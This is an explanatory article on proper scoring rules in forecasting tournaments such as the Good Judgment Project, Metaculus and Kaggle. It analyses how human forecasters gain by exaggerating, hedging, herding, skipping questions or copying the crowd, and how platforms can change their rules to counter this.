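# Scoring incentives and strategic answering in forecasting tournaments, and what they teach about grading AI systems that can abstain

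## How forecasts are scored and how a score can be gamed

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people put probabilities on future events and earn a score once the outcomes are known. The best-known one ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had five university-based teams forecast oil prices, changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe, clashes in the East China Sea, and other events. The teams recruited thousands of volunteers, pooled their probabilities by any method they chose, and submitted forecasts every day. One team, the Good Judgment Project, eliminated the other four after the second year (Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues, *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*). *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), by the project's leaders Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues,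 reports that the project's best pooled forecasts beat a simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%. A US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, puts the margin over the benchmark at about 70%. Each year the project also moved its top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

The format has since spread to public websites. Good Judgment Open belongs to the company that grew out of the project. It has more than 100,000 users, according to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, and the best can qualify for the company's professional panel. On Metaculus, another platform, forecasters collect points and sometimes compete for money. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran a third, CSET-Foretell, on technology and security policy. Its successors were INFER, at the University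 of Maryland, and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND has now closed the initiative, and its read-only archive lists a total of 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people. Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, holds a US college basketball contest every March, in which entrants submit a probability for every game that could take place. The 2026 edition drew 3,485 entries, according to LaRock (2026), *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*.

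### From probabilities to points

Each of these contests needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. The formula most people would write down first is a bad one because it can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. It scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so someone who said 80% gets 0.8 points if the event occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to the question of whether the next roll of a fair die will be a six. An honest forecaster says 17% and averages 0.72 points over the six possible rolls. A forecaster who says 5% averages 0.80, and one who says 30% averages 0.63.

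The expected score is a straight line in the report. With belief p and report r, it is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), and a sloping line is highest at one end. So the best report on the die is zero, even lower than 5%, and it scores 0.83 on average. Similarly, *Scoring Rules*, by Zhang and Ding, points out that someone who thinks snow is 60% likely should announce 100%.

The usual remedy comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, began from a standing complaint among meteorologists, that the "best" forecasts under an arbitrary scoring system might be best by that system only. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. It measures error, so lower is better. Saying 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't; saying 50% costs 0.25 either way.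 (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for all the possible outcomes, which doubles every number on a yes/no question. IARPA's tournament used that version, according to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, so its raw scores don't compare directly with most others.)

Squaring removes the reason to exaggerate, and the proof takes two lines. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects a score of

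p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r²

= p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term, (r − p)², is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so misreporting worsens the expected score by exactly that amount. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper.

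Under the same formula, a small misreport worsens a forecaster's expected score only slightly. Someone who believes 70% and reports 80% adds 0.01 to an expected penalty that would be 0.21 with an honest forecast. Reporting 95% adds 0.0625. Other incentives can outweigh penalties this small, and contestants usually have something at stake besides their expected score.

The other common rule, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is zero for a forecaster who put 100% on the truth and falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, so higher is better. For the die, Metaculus calculates that the honest forecast of 17% averages −0.45, while the 5% forecast that won under the naive rule averages −0.54. The log score differs most from the Brier score on confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one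 who says 99.9% does hardly any worse, at 0.998. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. Metaculus avoids infinite scores by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Organisers can easily make a proper score improper by accident. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed publishing one minus the square root of the average Brier score, since few people have any feel for squared probabilities. They stated that this "Brier Index" remains strictly proper because a lower Brier score always means a higher index. A reader correctly objected in the comments. On a single question, the square root undoes the square, leaving one minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is the naive rule from the die example. Over hundreds of questions the distortion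 is tiny, because no one answer moves the average much and the square root curve is nearly straight over such a short range. Honesty stays optimal if an organiser multiplies a proper score by a positive constant or adds a constant to it, but a nonlinear transformation, such as a prize schedule, carries no such guarantee.

### What a proper rule does not cover

The proof assumes that a forecaster wants the best expected score and has already decided to answer the question. Real contestants often violate one of these assumptions.

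LaRock, whose entry finished 21st in the Kaggle contest, relies on the first. Basketball fans know that upsets happen, so they feel an urge to lower a favourite's 93% a little. LaRock worked out that any such adjustment to a model's probability makes the Brier score worse on average, and that larger adjustments do more harm. This is the (r − p)² term again. The argument holds as long as the model's probability is the best available estimate, which it may not be if a fan has heard about an injury that the model doesn't account for. But the argument concerns average scores, and Kaggle ranks its entrants. For one earlier edition, Google's *One Shining AI Moment* announced $100,000 in prizes for the best performers. Reporting the honest probability may not give an entrant the best chance of finishing first among thousands, even though it gives the best average score.

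How a platform combines scores matters as much as the scoring rule. The simplest method is to average them, as Metaculus does on its Peer Accuracy leaderboard, with the stated aim of recognising people who research a few questions deeply. Answering a question with a lower expected score than usual reduces a forecaster's expected average, so averaging gives people a reason to be choosy. Metaculus's Baseline Accuracy leaderboard adds the scores up instead, to recognise people who forecast a lot. Under a sum, any question with a positive expected score is worth answering, even for someone who can only copy the crowd's forecast. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found both incentives on the platforms of the time, and a third wherever prizes went to the top few places.

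Many platforms also subtract the crowd's score on the same question, because a raw Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions were. RAND's archive ranks its forecasters by a relative Brier score of this kind, and Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of its own version, the peer score. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly on each question, because one person's forecast barely affects the crowd's score. But the subtraction changes which questions are attractive to answer. A coin toss that everybody puts at 50% worsens a good Brier average but adds zero to a relative score. Under relative scoring, forecasters gain by finding questions where the crowd has made a mistake.

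### Extremizing, hedging, herding and selective answering

An office football pool illustrates how people may respond. Suppose colleagues give a probability of a home win for each match and can see each other's entries, and whoever has the lowest average Brier score in May wins the money.

On the last weekend of a tournament, a forecaster in third place believes the home side has a 70% chance of winning but writes 95%. This is *extremizing*, which means stating a probability closer to 0 or 1 than one believes. It worsens the forecaster's expected score by 0.0625. But everyone else wrote 70%, so an honest 70% would have left the forecaster in third place.

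The leader has the opposite worry. She thinks the home side has a 40% chance of winning, and her only close rival has written 70%. If she writes 40% and the home side wins, the rival gains 0.27 on her in that match. If she writes 65% instead, he gains about 0.03. She too gives up 0.0625 of expected score, but her lead is then nearly safe. *Hedging* here means protecting a lead by stating a probability closer to rivals' forecasts than one's own belief is.

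Forecasters with no lead to protect may still copy the crowd through *herding*, which means moving towards other people's forecasts further than the information behind them justifies. For example, a newcomer who would have said 40% sees that colleagues have said about 70% and writes 68%, though the colleagues have all read the same match previews. Some movement is often sensible, because other people may know something. Herding is therefore hard to detect from the forecasts alone, since they don't show how much the newcomer had reason to learn from the others.

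A colleague might forecast only the matches in which the champions play the bottom club. This is *selective answering*, choosing which questions to answer because of the effect on one's score. If every match has a 95% favourite, an honest forecaster expects a Brier score of about 0.05, which looks excellent to anyone who doesn't know how easy the matches were to predict.

Organisers also extremize, and for them it is a legitimate technique. When forecasters each hold different pieces of the evidence, the average of their probabilities tends to be too close to 50%, because each was cautious without knowing what the others knew. The organiser can correct for this by moving the average closer to 0% or 100%. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* gives the example of an average of 70% that might become 90%. The Good Judgment Project's method multiplied the log odds, the logarithm of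 p/(1 − p), and going from 70% to 90% means multiplying them by about 2.6. Tetlock and colleagues credit this step with a 35% improvement over unweighted averaging. Extremizing the aggregate does not misstate anyone's belief, whereas the man in third place in the football pool hid his. But if the forecasters have already exaggerated their probabilities, the usual correction will overshoot.

### Distortion without intent

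Some forecasters openly game a score. Sempere and Lawsen quote one from the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, who commented on a question about antitrust suits against large technology companies: "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points". The forecaster added that the question could only resolve negatively years later, when they would probably no longer care about their predictions on the platform.

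Most cases are probably less deliberate. Sempere and Lawsen also examined a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. The early probabilities looked too high, an error that the platform's scoring encouraged, but Sempere and Lawsen doubted that anyone had inflated them on purpose. Forecasters treat points as feedback on how well they are forecasting, so if the scoring rewards a bias, people who are sincerely trying to improve will learn that bias.

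A leaderboard can also favour exaggerators even when nobody is responding to incentives. Metaculus works through a question with a true 80% chance of Yes, using its Baseline score, a rescaled log score on which a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. A forecaster who says 80% gets +68 for a Yes and −132 for a No, or +28 in expectation. One who says 99% gets +99 or −564, an expected −34. Because the score is proper, the exaggerator does worse on average, but after one such question the exaggerator is ahead four times in five. After three independent questions the exaggerator is ahead slightly more than half the time, and after ten about one time in nine. Anyone who recruits from the top of a short leaderboard will therefore pick up some people who habitually overstate. Over a hundred such questions the exaggerator would stay ahead less than one time in a thousand. This is a good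 reason for a rule that Sempere and Lawsen describe at Good Judgment Open, where a forecaster needed more than 100 predictions, as well as a place in the top 2%, to become a Superforecaster.

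## Theory: why a prize for first place rewards dishonest probabilities

Suppose two people enter a contest with one question. Both believe the event has a 70% chance of happening, and the better Brier score wins. If both report 70%, they tie, and a coin toss gives each a 50% chance of the prize. If one of them reports 71% instead, that entrant wins whenever the event happens, so their chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%. The misreport worsens their expected Brier score by 0.0001.

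The rival can reason the same way and report 72%, and each has an incentive to go higher until both report 100%. Neither then gains by reporting less, because a lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen, which has a 30% chance, while a tie gives each a 50% chance of winning. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Each entrant is as likely to win as when both were honest, but their expected Brier scores have worsened from 0.21 to 0.30. The organiser has learned only that both entrants think the event is more likely than not.

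Entrants who disagree face the same temptation. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) imagine two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80% likely and another who thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports anything above 90%, she wins whenever it does happen, which she considers 80% likely. The paper proposes awarding prizes by lottery instead.

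In a larger field, some entrants bet on the less likely outcome. With three entrants who all believe an event has a 70% chance, all three still report 100%, because anyone who reported less would win 30% of the time instead of a third of the time. With ten entrants, seven report 100% and three report 0%. Each has a 10% chance of winning, and anyone who switched sides would join a more crowded group and do worse. An honest report of 70% would never win, because someone will always have reported the actual outcome with certainty. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, proved that this pattern holds whenever the field is large enough and everyone shares one belief, with all reports at 0% or 100% in proportions close to the true odds. An organiser could recover the probability by averaging the entries, but would learn almost nothing from the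 winning entry alone.

However, Frongillo and colleagues guarantee an equilibrium in which each entrant makes a fixed choice only for very large fields, with at least 2,048 entrants for ten yes/no questions and 4,096 for eleven. Kaggle's 2026 basketball contest had 3,485 entries, too few for the guarantee to cover even eleven questions. The researchers do not settle what happens in smaller fields, but suspect that less extreme reports may win there.

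### When entrants also care about their scores

Most contestants care about their scores as well as about winning. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters predicting one event. Each forecaster's payoff combines a proper score with a bonus for beating the other, which can be a prize or the pleasure of winning. In this model, a competitive forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe, even against an honest rival.

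A simple case of this kind has an exact solution. Suppose that beating the rival is worth as much to an entrant as improving the Brier score by b. The two start from even odds and then receive separate evidence. The rival is honest and well calibrated, meaning that events to which the rival gives 70% happen 70% of the time, and is equally likely to report any probability from 0 to 1. An entrant who believes p and reports r then wins with probability

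pr² + (1 − p)(1 − r)²

The entrant wants to maximise b times this chance, minus the cost of misreporting, (r − p)². For b below 1, the best report satisfies

r − ½ = (p − ½) × (1 + b)/(1 − b)

and stops at 0% or 100% when the formula would go beyond them. So the entrant stretches every belief away from 50% by a constant factor. If b is 0.2 the factor is 1.5: a belief of 60% becomes a report of 65%, 70% becomes 80%, and anything above about 83% becomes 100%. Moving from 70% to 80% costs 0.01 in expected Brier score and raises the chance of winning from 37% to 46%.

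Lichtendahl and Winkler also looked for equilibria in which both forecasters care about winning. In the opening example, if both entrants have the same bonus of 0.2 and both believe 70%, each gains by reporting one point more than the other until the reports reach about 98%. Beyond that, an entrant does better to return to an honest 70%, which wins if the event doesn't happen. But then the rival needs to report only 71%, and the reports start rising again, so no fixed pair of reports is stable. In equilibrium, both entrants choose their reports at random from the range between 70% and 98%, with an average of about 89%. Each still wins half the time, and each has an expected Brier score of 0.25, the same as if they had answered 50%.

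With the stretch factor of 1.5, events that these forecasters put at 80% happen only 70% of the time. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that well-calibrated people produce this record when they compete, although it would usually be interpreted as overconfidence. So a tournament record alone can't show that its forecasters misjudge what they know.

A reader who understands the incentive can reverse its effect. In the example, this means dividing a report's distance from 50% by 1.5, so that a reported 80% becomes 70% again. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker who adjusts appropriately can still be well calibrated. This is hard in practice because the reader has to know how much each forecaster cares about winning, since adjusting an honest forecaster's 80% would distort it. Reports of 100% can't be corrected, because the forecaster may have believed 84% or 99%.

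Exaggeration can even make a crowd's average more accurate. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) studies contests to estimate a number, in which each forecaster has both shared and private information. Competitors exaggerate by giving extra weight to their private information, and the average of their forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. An honest average gives too much weight to the shared information, because every forecast includes it. Organisers extremize the aggregate to deal with a similar problem. Witkowski and colleagues accept the 2013 result but note that methods like extremizing consistently beat simple averages in practice and can take advantage of honest reports. The gain from exaggeration therefore matters mainly to organisers who would otherwise use a simple average.

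### Why trailing entrants gamble and leaders play safe

All these incentives arise because a misreport changes the spread of possible results. Two entrants who make the same report on a question get the same score whatever happens, so the question cannot change the gap between them. If their reports differ by d, the gap between their totals will be 2d larger under one outcome than under the other. A small misreport changes this difference far more than it lowers the expected score. For example, moving an honest forecast one percentage point further from a rival's increases the difference by 0.02 but lowers the expected score by only 0.0001.

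Suppose an entrant trails by 0.15 in total Brier score with 20 questions left. Both entrants believe 70% on every question, and the leader will report 70% every time. If the trailing entrant does the same, the gap stays at 0.15 and the leader wins. If the trailing entrant instead reports 100% on two of the questions and both events happen, the gain is 0.09 on each, which is enough to take the lead. This gives the trailing entrant a 49% chance of winning but worsens their expected total score by 0.18. A leader who knew which two questions were chosen could cancel the gamble by copying those reports.

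Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004) showed in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* that, in contests generally, a contestant in a weak position should make the result as variable as possible, and one in a strong position should do the opposite. A football team that is losing late in a match sends its defenders forward for the same reason. In a forecasting contest, the trailing entrant increases variability by moving away from rivals' reports, usually by extremizing, and the leader reduces it by hedging towards them.

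In *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (2004), the same three researchers found that taking risks raises a contestant's chance of winning when fewer than half the contestants win, and lowers it when more than half do. If only a few can win, an average performance isn't good enough. A title for the top 2%, such as the Good Judgment Project's superforecaster status, therefore rewards risk even among forecasters who start on equal terms. A rule that removed only the worst tenth would reward caution.

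### An expert against a novice

Contestants in a real tournament differ in what they know. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contest between one expert, who knows the true probability of every event, and novices who know nothing. Each event has a favourite outcome and an upset, and the upset has a probability p below one half. The novices can't tell which outcome is the favourite, so their honest report is always 50%.

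With one question and one novice, the equilibrium has the expert reporting 100% for the favourite and the novice picking a side at random and reporting 100% for it. Half the time the novice picks the favourite too, and they tie. Otherwise the expert wins if the favourite comes in. The expert's chance of winning is

½ × ½ + ½ × (1 − p) = ¾ − p/2

With a 90% favourite, the expert wins 70% of the time. The 2024 preprint of the same work explains why neither player would do better by answering honestly. An expert who reported 90% would usually lose, instead of tying, when the novice guessed the same side, and would win only half the time overall. A novice who reported 50% would win only if there were an upset, which has a 10% chance, whereas guessing a side at random gives a 30% chance of winning.

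An honest expert can do even worse when there are two questions. If each has a 60% favourite, a novice who knows nothing and answers 50% to both gets a total Brier score of 0.50. When one favourite wins and the other loses, the honest expert scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 and loses to the novice. The honest expert beats the novice only when both favourites win, which happens 36% of the time. By reporting 100% on one favourite and 50% on the other, the expert would win 60% of the time.

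In the equilibrium that Monroe and colleagues found for this case, both players randomise. The expert sometimes answers as described above and sometimes answers 50% to both questions. The novice usually answers 50% to both, but occasionally reports 25% or 75% instead. The expert never answers either question honestly and wins 56% of the time, whereas an expert who stayed honest would win 44%.

### Do more questions make entrants honest?

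Monroe and colleagues' first theorem is a counterexample to the usual defence of prize contests, which is that luck matters less in real contests because they have many more than one or two questions. They call this defence folklore and quote the mathematician David Aldous, who wrote in 2019 that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest.'"

Suppose the contest has 32 questions, each with a 90% favourite that only the expert can identify. The novices report 50% on every question and finish with a total Brier score of 8. An honest expert adds 0.01 to their total for each favourite that wins and 0.81 for each that loses, so they need at least 23 winning favourites to finish below 8. An expert who reports 70%, halfway between the true 90% and the novices' 50%, adds 0.09 for each win and 0.49 for each loss, and needs only 20. Hedging worsens the expert's expected total from 2.88 to 4.16 but raises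 their chance of winning the contest from 99.92% to 99.999%.

An expert who hedges halfway never loses a contest that honesty would have won. If favourites win at least 70% of the questions, the hedged reports beat the novices'. If favourites win fewer, a report of 70% scores better than a report of 90%, so an honest expert who beat the novices would have beaten them by hedging too. Monroe and colleagues extended the argument to experts and novices whose reports are only close to their beliefs, so with enough questions, no equilibrium exists in which everyone is even approximately honest. With more questions, the theorem also rules out equilibria with larger departures from honesty.

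They give the move from 90% to 70% as an example that works with 32 or more questions, but the theorem's stated conditions are stricter and would require about 2,300. The calculation above holds at 32 because its novices report exactly 50%.

The theorem refutes the claim that a long enough contest always makes honest reporting an equilibrium. It is much weaker evidence against the practical belief behind the folklore. Hedging raises the example expert's chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and someone who already wins 99.92% of the time may not bother. Monroe and colleagues measure honesty by how far reports lie from beliefs. They acknowledge that it is more commonly judged by whether honest reporting comes close to maximising the entrant's payoff, and the honest expert easily meets that standard.

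The example also assumes that the expert knows how far behind everyone else is. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organisers should show less on the leaderboard, because entrants who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to misreport.

Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, even with hedging, the best forecaster wins with high probability in at least one equilibrium, given enough questions. That might satisfy an organiser who only wants to find talent, but hedging is a bigger problem for one who wants to use the probabilities, because the expert reported 70% for favourites they knew were 90% likely.

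### When two entrants stay close to honest

Monroe and colleagues also proved a result that supports the folklore for two closely matched entrants. While the other questions remain uncertain, an entrant's chance of winning rises along an S-shaped curve as their score on any one question increases. The middle of the curve is nearly straight, so each extra hundredth of a point there adds about the same amount to the chance of winning. An entrant in that range who wants to win should therefore maximise expected score, which under a proper rule means reporting honestly.

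This limits how far a forecaster can misreport and still benefit. Let β be the slope of the straight line and ε the greatest distance between the line and the curve. A misreport of size d lowers the expected score, which reduces the chance of winning by βd², while the bend in the curve can raise that chance by at most 2ε. Misreporting by more than √(2ε/β) therefore never improves the chance of winning.

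Three conditions keep the entrants on the straight part:

- Each is unsure what the other will report, so that the score difference on every question has some spread and varies smoothly.
- The difference between their total scores has a standard deviation of at least 4, whatever the entrant reports.
- The contest is close. Honest reporting gives an entrant at least roughly a 20% chance of winning, and no report gives more than roughly 80%.

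The last two conditions are hard to satisfy together. Suppose two entrants' probabilities differ by 20 percentage points on every question, and the events are close to coin tosses. After 400 questions, the standard deviation of the difference in their total scores is 4. But if one entrant always gives the true probability, that entrant's expected lead is 16, or four standard deviations, and the contest is no longer close. Over a long tournament, both conditions can hold only for entrants whose errors are about equally large.

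When they do hold, the limit on misreporting shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of that standard deviation. At best, this is one over the fourth root of the number of questions, so sixteen times as many questions would halve the limit. But a limit of 100 percentage points or more restricts no one, and with the constants in the preprint's proof, the limit falls below that only after more than 26 million questions. Matched rivals may well be nearly honest long before then, and the argument about the straight part of the curve gives a reason to expect it, but the proof doesn't establish it for a tournament of realistic length.

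It also covers only two entrants. In a group of ten equally good forecasters, each has to beat the best of nine others, whose score will typically be about one and a half standard deviations better than average if their results are independent. So each of them, however skilled, is in the position of a trailing entrant. Monroe and colleagues expect good forecasters in such a group to extremize, but have not proved it. They expect a lone leader to hedge, but it is also unsettled whether the weaker entrants should extremize in response. They conjecture that extremizing doesn't help those entrants in very long contests, because their numerical experiments found no extremizing strategy that worked.

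## Theory: when it pays to skip a question, copy the crowd or answer early

Every entrant answered every question in the contests described in the previous section. On most platforms, however, forecasters choose which questions to answer, and they can improve their scores through that choice while reporting every probability honestly.

Whether answering a question improves a forecaster's score depends on how skipped questions are scored. If a skip counts as a Brier score of 0.16, answering helps anyone who expects to do better than 0.16. Skips have a value under every scoring system, even if the organisers never chose one, because leaving a question out of the calculation also affects the final score.

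| How the platform ranks people | Value of a skipped question | When an honest forecaster gains by answering |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | The forecaster's own average | When they expect to beat their own average |
| Average relative score | The forecaster's own average margin over the crowd | When they expect a bigger margin than usual |
| Sum of relative scores | Zero | When they expect to beat the crowd at all |
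| Average Brier score, with the crowd's forecast in every gap | The crowd's score | When they expect to beat the crowd at all |
| Average Brier score, with 50% in every gap | 0.25 | Always, except on a coin toss |

### Skipping to protect an average

A forecaster who knows that an event has probability q, and says so, expects a Brier score of q(1 − q). This is highest for a coin toss and falls towards zero as the event becomes more predictable. Sempere and Lawsen used this to work out which questions a forecaster should avoid. Suppose someone has an average score of 0.16. A question with a true probability of 20% or 80% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so answering it would not change the average in expectation. Any question in between would worsen the average in expectation, so the forecaster should skip all such questions, even when the exact probability is known.

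A forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen this person's average whether or not the event occurred. For example, a forecast of 45% scores 0.2025 at best, when the event doesn't occur.

Tetlock advises aspiring superforecasters to "focus on questions where your hard work is likely to pay off", which is sensible advice about research time. But Sempere and Lawsen object that a platform that wants answers to particular questions has no reason to reward people for finding easier ones.

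Skipping also raises the standard for the next question. Suppose the true probabilities range evenly from 0% to 100% and a forecaster knows them all. Answering everything gives an average score of about 0.167, so they should drop the questions between 21% and 79%. That lowers the average to 0.091. A question at 15%, which would have improved the original average, now worsens it, so they should drop everything between 10% and 90%. The process continues until only the most predictable question remains. An averaged leaderboard therefore needs a minimum number of answers, such as Metaculus's 40-question rule, and even then the best strategy is to answer only as many questions as the rule requires, choosing the easiest.

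Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't solve the problem if the platform still averages the results. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and one forecaster knows that it won't happen. By answering 0%, this forecaster beats the crowd by only 0.0025, or 0.005 on the doubled Brier scale that Good Judgment Open uses. (Sempere and Lawsen give 0.00125, which is too low, but the error doesn't affect their argument.) They observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so a perfect answer on this question would worsen such a forecaster's average.

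### Sums and filled gaps

When relative scores are summed, the same perfect answer adds a little to the forecaster's total, and a skip adds nothing. Sempere and Lawsen agree that summing the scores removes the reason to withhold the answer.

They also suggest another remedy. The platform would treat everyone as having forecast the community median until they enter a forecast of their own, and would then average each person's Brier scores over all the questions. Sempere and Lawsen expect this to punish people for leaving a bad median uncorrected, in a way that relative scores don't, but to give no reward for moving first. In fact, both methods produce the same ranking if the relative score uses the same median as its benchmark. With N questions, where b is the forecaster's Brier score on a question and c is the median's, the average is

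(sum of c over all N questions + sum of (b − c) over the answered ones) / N

The first sum is the same for everybody, and the second is the summed relative score. Seeing the result as a Brier average may make a forecaster feel worse about an uncorrected mistake, but it doesn't change their rank.

An organiser can instead put 50% in every gap, which costs 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster who knows the true probability expects a loss of q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.25, so skipping gives them no advantage. For a forecaster who reports r, the comparison is almost as simple. Answering beats the 50% fill-in, on average, if

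(r − q)² < (½ − q)²

Answering improves a forecaster's expected score if the forecast is closer to the true probability than 50% is. Someone who says 90% for an event with a 60% chance would do better on average by skipping it. But people who believe their forecasts expect to gain by answering, so overconfident forecasters will answer as readily as well-calibrated ones. Metaculus's Baseline score works the same way, since a 50% forecast and a missing forecast both score zero.

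The same comparison explains a weakness of prediction markets, where traders bet on events. According to the Alignment Forum's *Scoring Rules* page, ranking people by profit discourages forecasts on long-term questions. A trader who skips a question can use the money elsewhere, so skipping becomes more valuable the longer a bet would tie the money up.

Researchers who only want to measure skill can try to avoid assigning a score to skipped questions. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, recommend item response theory, a statistical method from psychological testing. It estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together, so researchers can compare people who answered different questions. The simplest version assumes that every question draws on the same skill, which is doubtful when people choose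 their questions. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster who knows the car industry may do well on car sales and badly on insurance. If that forecaster answers only the car questions, the model will overestimate how well they would do on the rest.

### Copying the crowd

When a platform adds up relative scores, someone who knows nothing about a question may still gain by copying the crowd's forecast. Sempere and Lawsen proved this for platforms that subtract the average of the other forecasters' Brier scores.

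Suppose three people forecast 50%, 70% and 90%, and a newcomer copies their mean, 70%. If the event happens, the three score 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117, and the newcomer scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the average is 0.517 and the newcomer scores 0.49. The newcomer beats the average by 0.027 either way.

Copying works because the Brier score is convex, meaning that it penalises large errors more than proportionately. If m is the mean forecast and o is the outcome, then

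average of (pᵢ − o)² = (m − o)² + average of (pᵢ − m)²

The left side is the forecasters' average score, and (m − o)² is the copier's score. The last term is the variance of the forecasts, which measures how much the forecasters disagree and can't be negative. So whatever the outcome, the copier beats the average score by exactly the variance, and the gain is zero only when all the forecasts are the same.

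An expert who knows the true probability also expects to gain the variance, plus the square of the crowd's error. If the crowd's mean is wrong by 20 percentage points and people disagree as much as in the example, the expert expects to gain 0.067 per question, or 1.33 over 20 questions. Someone who copies the mean on 100 questions with the same disagreement expects to gain 2.67.

To calculate a Peer score, Metaculus subtracts the average of the other forecasters' log scores from the forecaster's own, and a similar argument applies. In the example, the copier would get a Peer score of about +3 if the event happened and +20 if it didn't. The median Peer score on the site was +2 as of November 2023. The Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, usually earns a positive Peer score too, because it is less noisy than most of the forecasts in it.

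Copying the crowd was also attractive under the points system that Metaculus used until late 2023. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, then among the site's top 50 forecasters, judged that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median "with no thought". They also found that at least one person in the top ten had done worse per question than the community prediction. Metaculus has since hidden the crowd's forecast for the first part of many tournament questions. In its worked example, a simple copying bot therefore has nothing to enter for the first two days.

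Copying can make the crowd's forecast less accurate because copiers are slow to update on news. If 20 active forecasters raise their probabilities from 30% to 60% after an announcement but 20 copiers stay at 30%, the mean rises only to 45%. Sempere and Lawsen expect people who copy for easy points to update less often than others. They worry less about newcomers who adjust the median slightly, since the adjustments may improve the crowd's forecast and the newcomers get practice.

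### The developer's reply

Cultivate Labs builds the software behind Good Judgment Open and built the platform for CSET-Foretell and its successors. One of its developers, who posts as BenRoesch, replied to Sempere and Lawsen that copying the crowd is "moot" on these sites, because a forecaster gets the same result by not forecasting.

For yes/no questions the developer is essentially right, because Cultivate uses a different benchmark from the one in the proof. According to Schuler and colleagues, it subtracts the median of the forecasters' daily Brier scores instead of the mean. On a yes/no question, higher probabilities always score better if the event happens and worse if it doesn't, so the person with the median forecast also has the median score. In the example, this is the person who said 70%. Anyone who copies that forecast scores zero, the same as someone who skips. (With an even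 number of forecasters, the two can differ slightly.)

But the crowd forecast on display may not be the median. RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes it as initially the mean. If five people forecast 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 36%, the median is 4% and the mean is 10%. Copying the mean is then a bet that it is more accurate than the median, and in this example it gains on average only if the true probability is above 7%.

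Copying can still be a sure gain on questions with more than two options. Suppose a question has three options, and each of three forecasters gives 80% to a different one and 10% to each of the others. Whichever option is correct, one forecaster scores 0.06 on the doubled scale and the other two score 1.46, so the median is 1.46. A copier who enters the mean, one third for each option, scores 0.67 in every case.

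BenRoesch also defended letting people choose their questions, because relative scores encourage them to forecast where they think they can improve the crowd's forecast, "which is exactly what we want". This is a good argument when the platform adds up scores and its organisers mainly want an accurate pooled forecast. They lose little when a forecaster who agrees with the crowd works on something else.

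However, the score rewards improvements according to their squared size, regardless of importance. Correcting a crowd's forecast of a nuclear exchange from 0.1% to 5% earns an expected 0.0024, while correcting its forecast of a routine vote from 50% to 60% earns 0.01. The developer's argument is also weaker when a platform uses its leaderboard to identify talented people, as Good Judgment Open does, because a summed score depends on how many questions someone has time for and an averaged score depends on which questions they avoid.

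BenRoesch acknowledged "edge cases" in question selection but said that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem. For a site short of forecasters, this is a good reason not to make them answer every question, but it doesn't justify ranking them by a plain average score, which gives good forecasters a reason to answer fewer questions.

### Answering early

A question that stays open for months works like a series of daily questions, because platforms keep scoring a forecast until the forecaster changes it. Forecasters can therefore skip days as well as whole questions. If a platform averages scores only over the days when a forecaster had a forecast in place, forecasters can score better by waiting, because later days are usually easier. Schuler and colleagues describe a two-day question where one person forecasts 75% on both days and another forecasts 75% only on the second.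 Both get the same Brier score, although the first person answered with less information.

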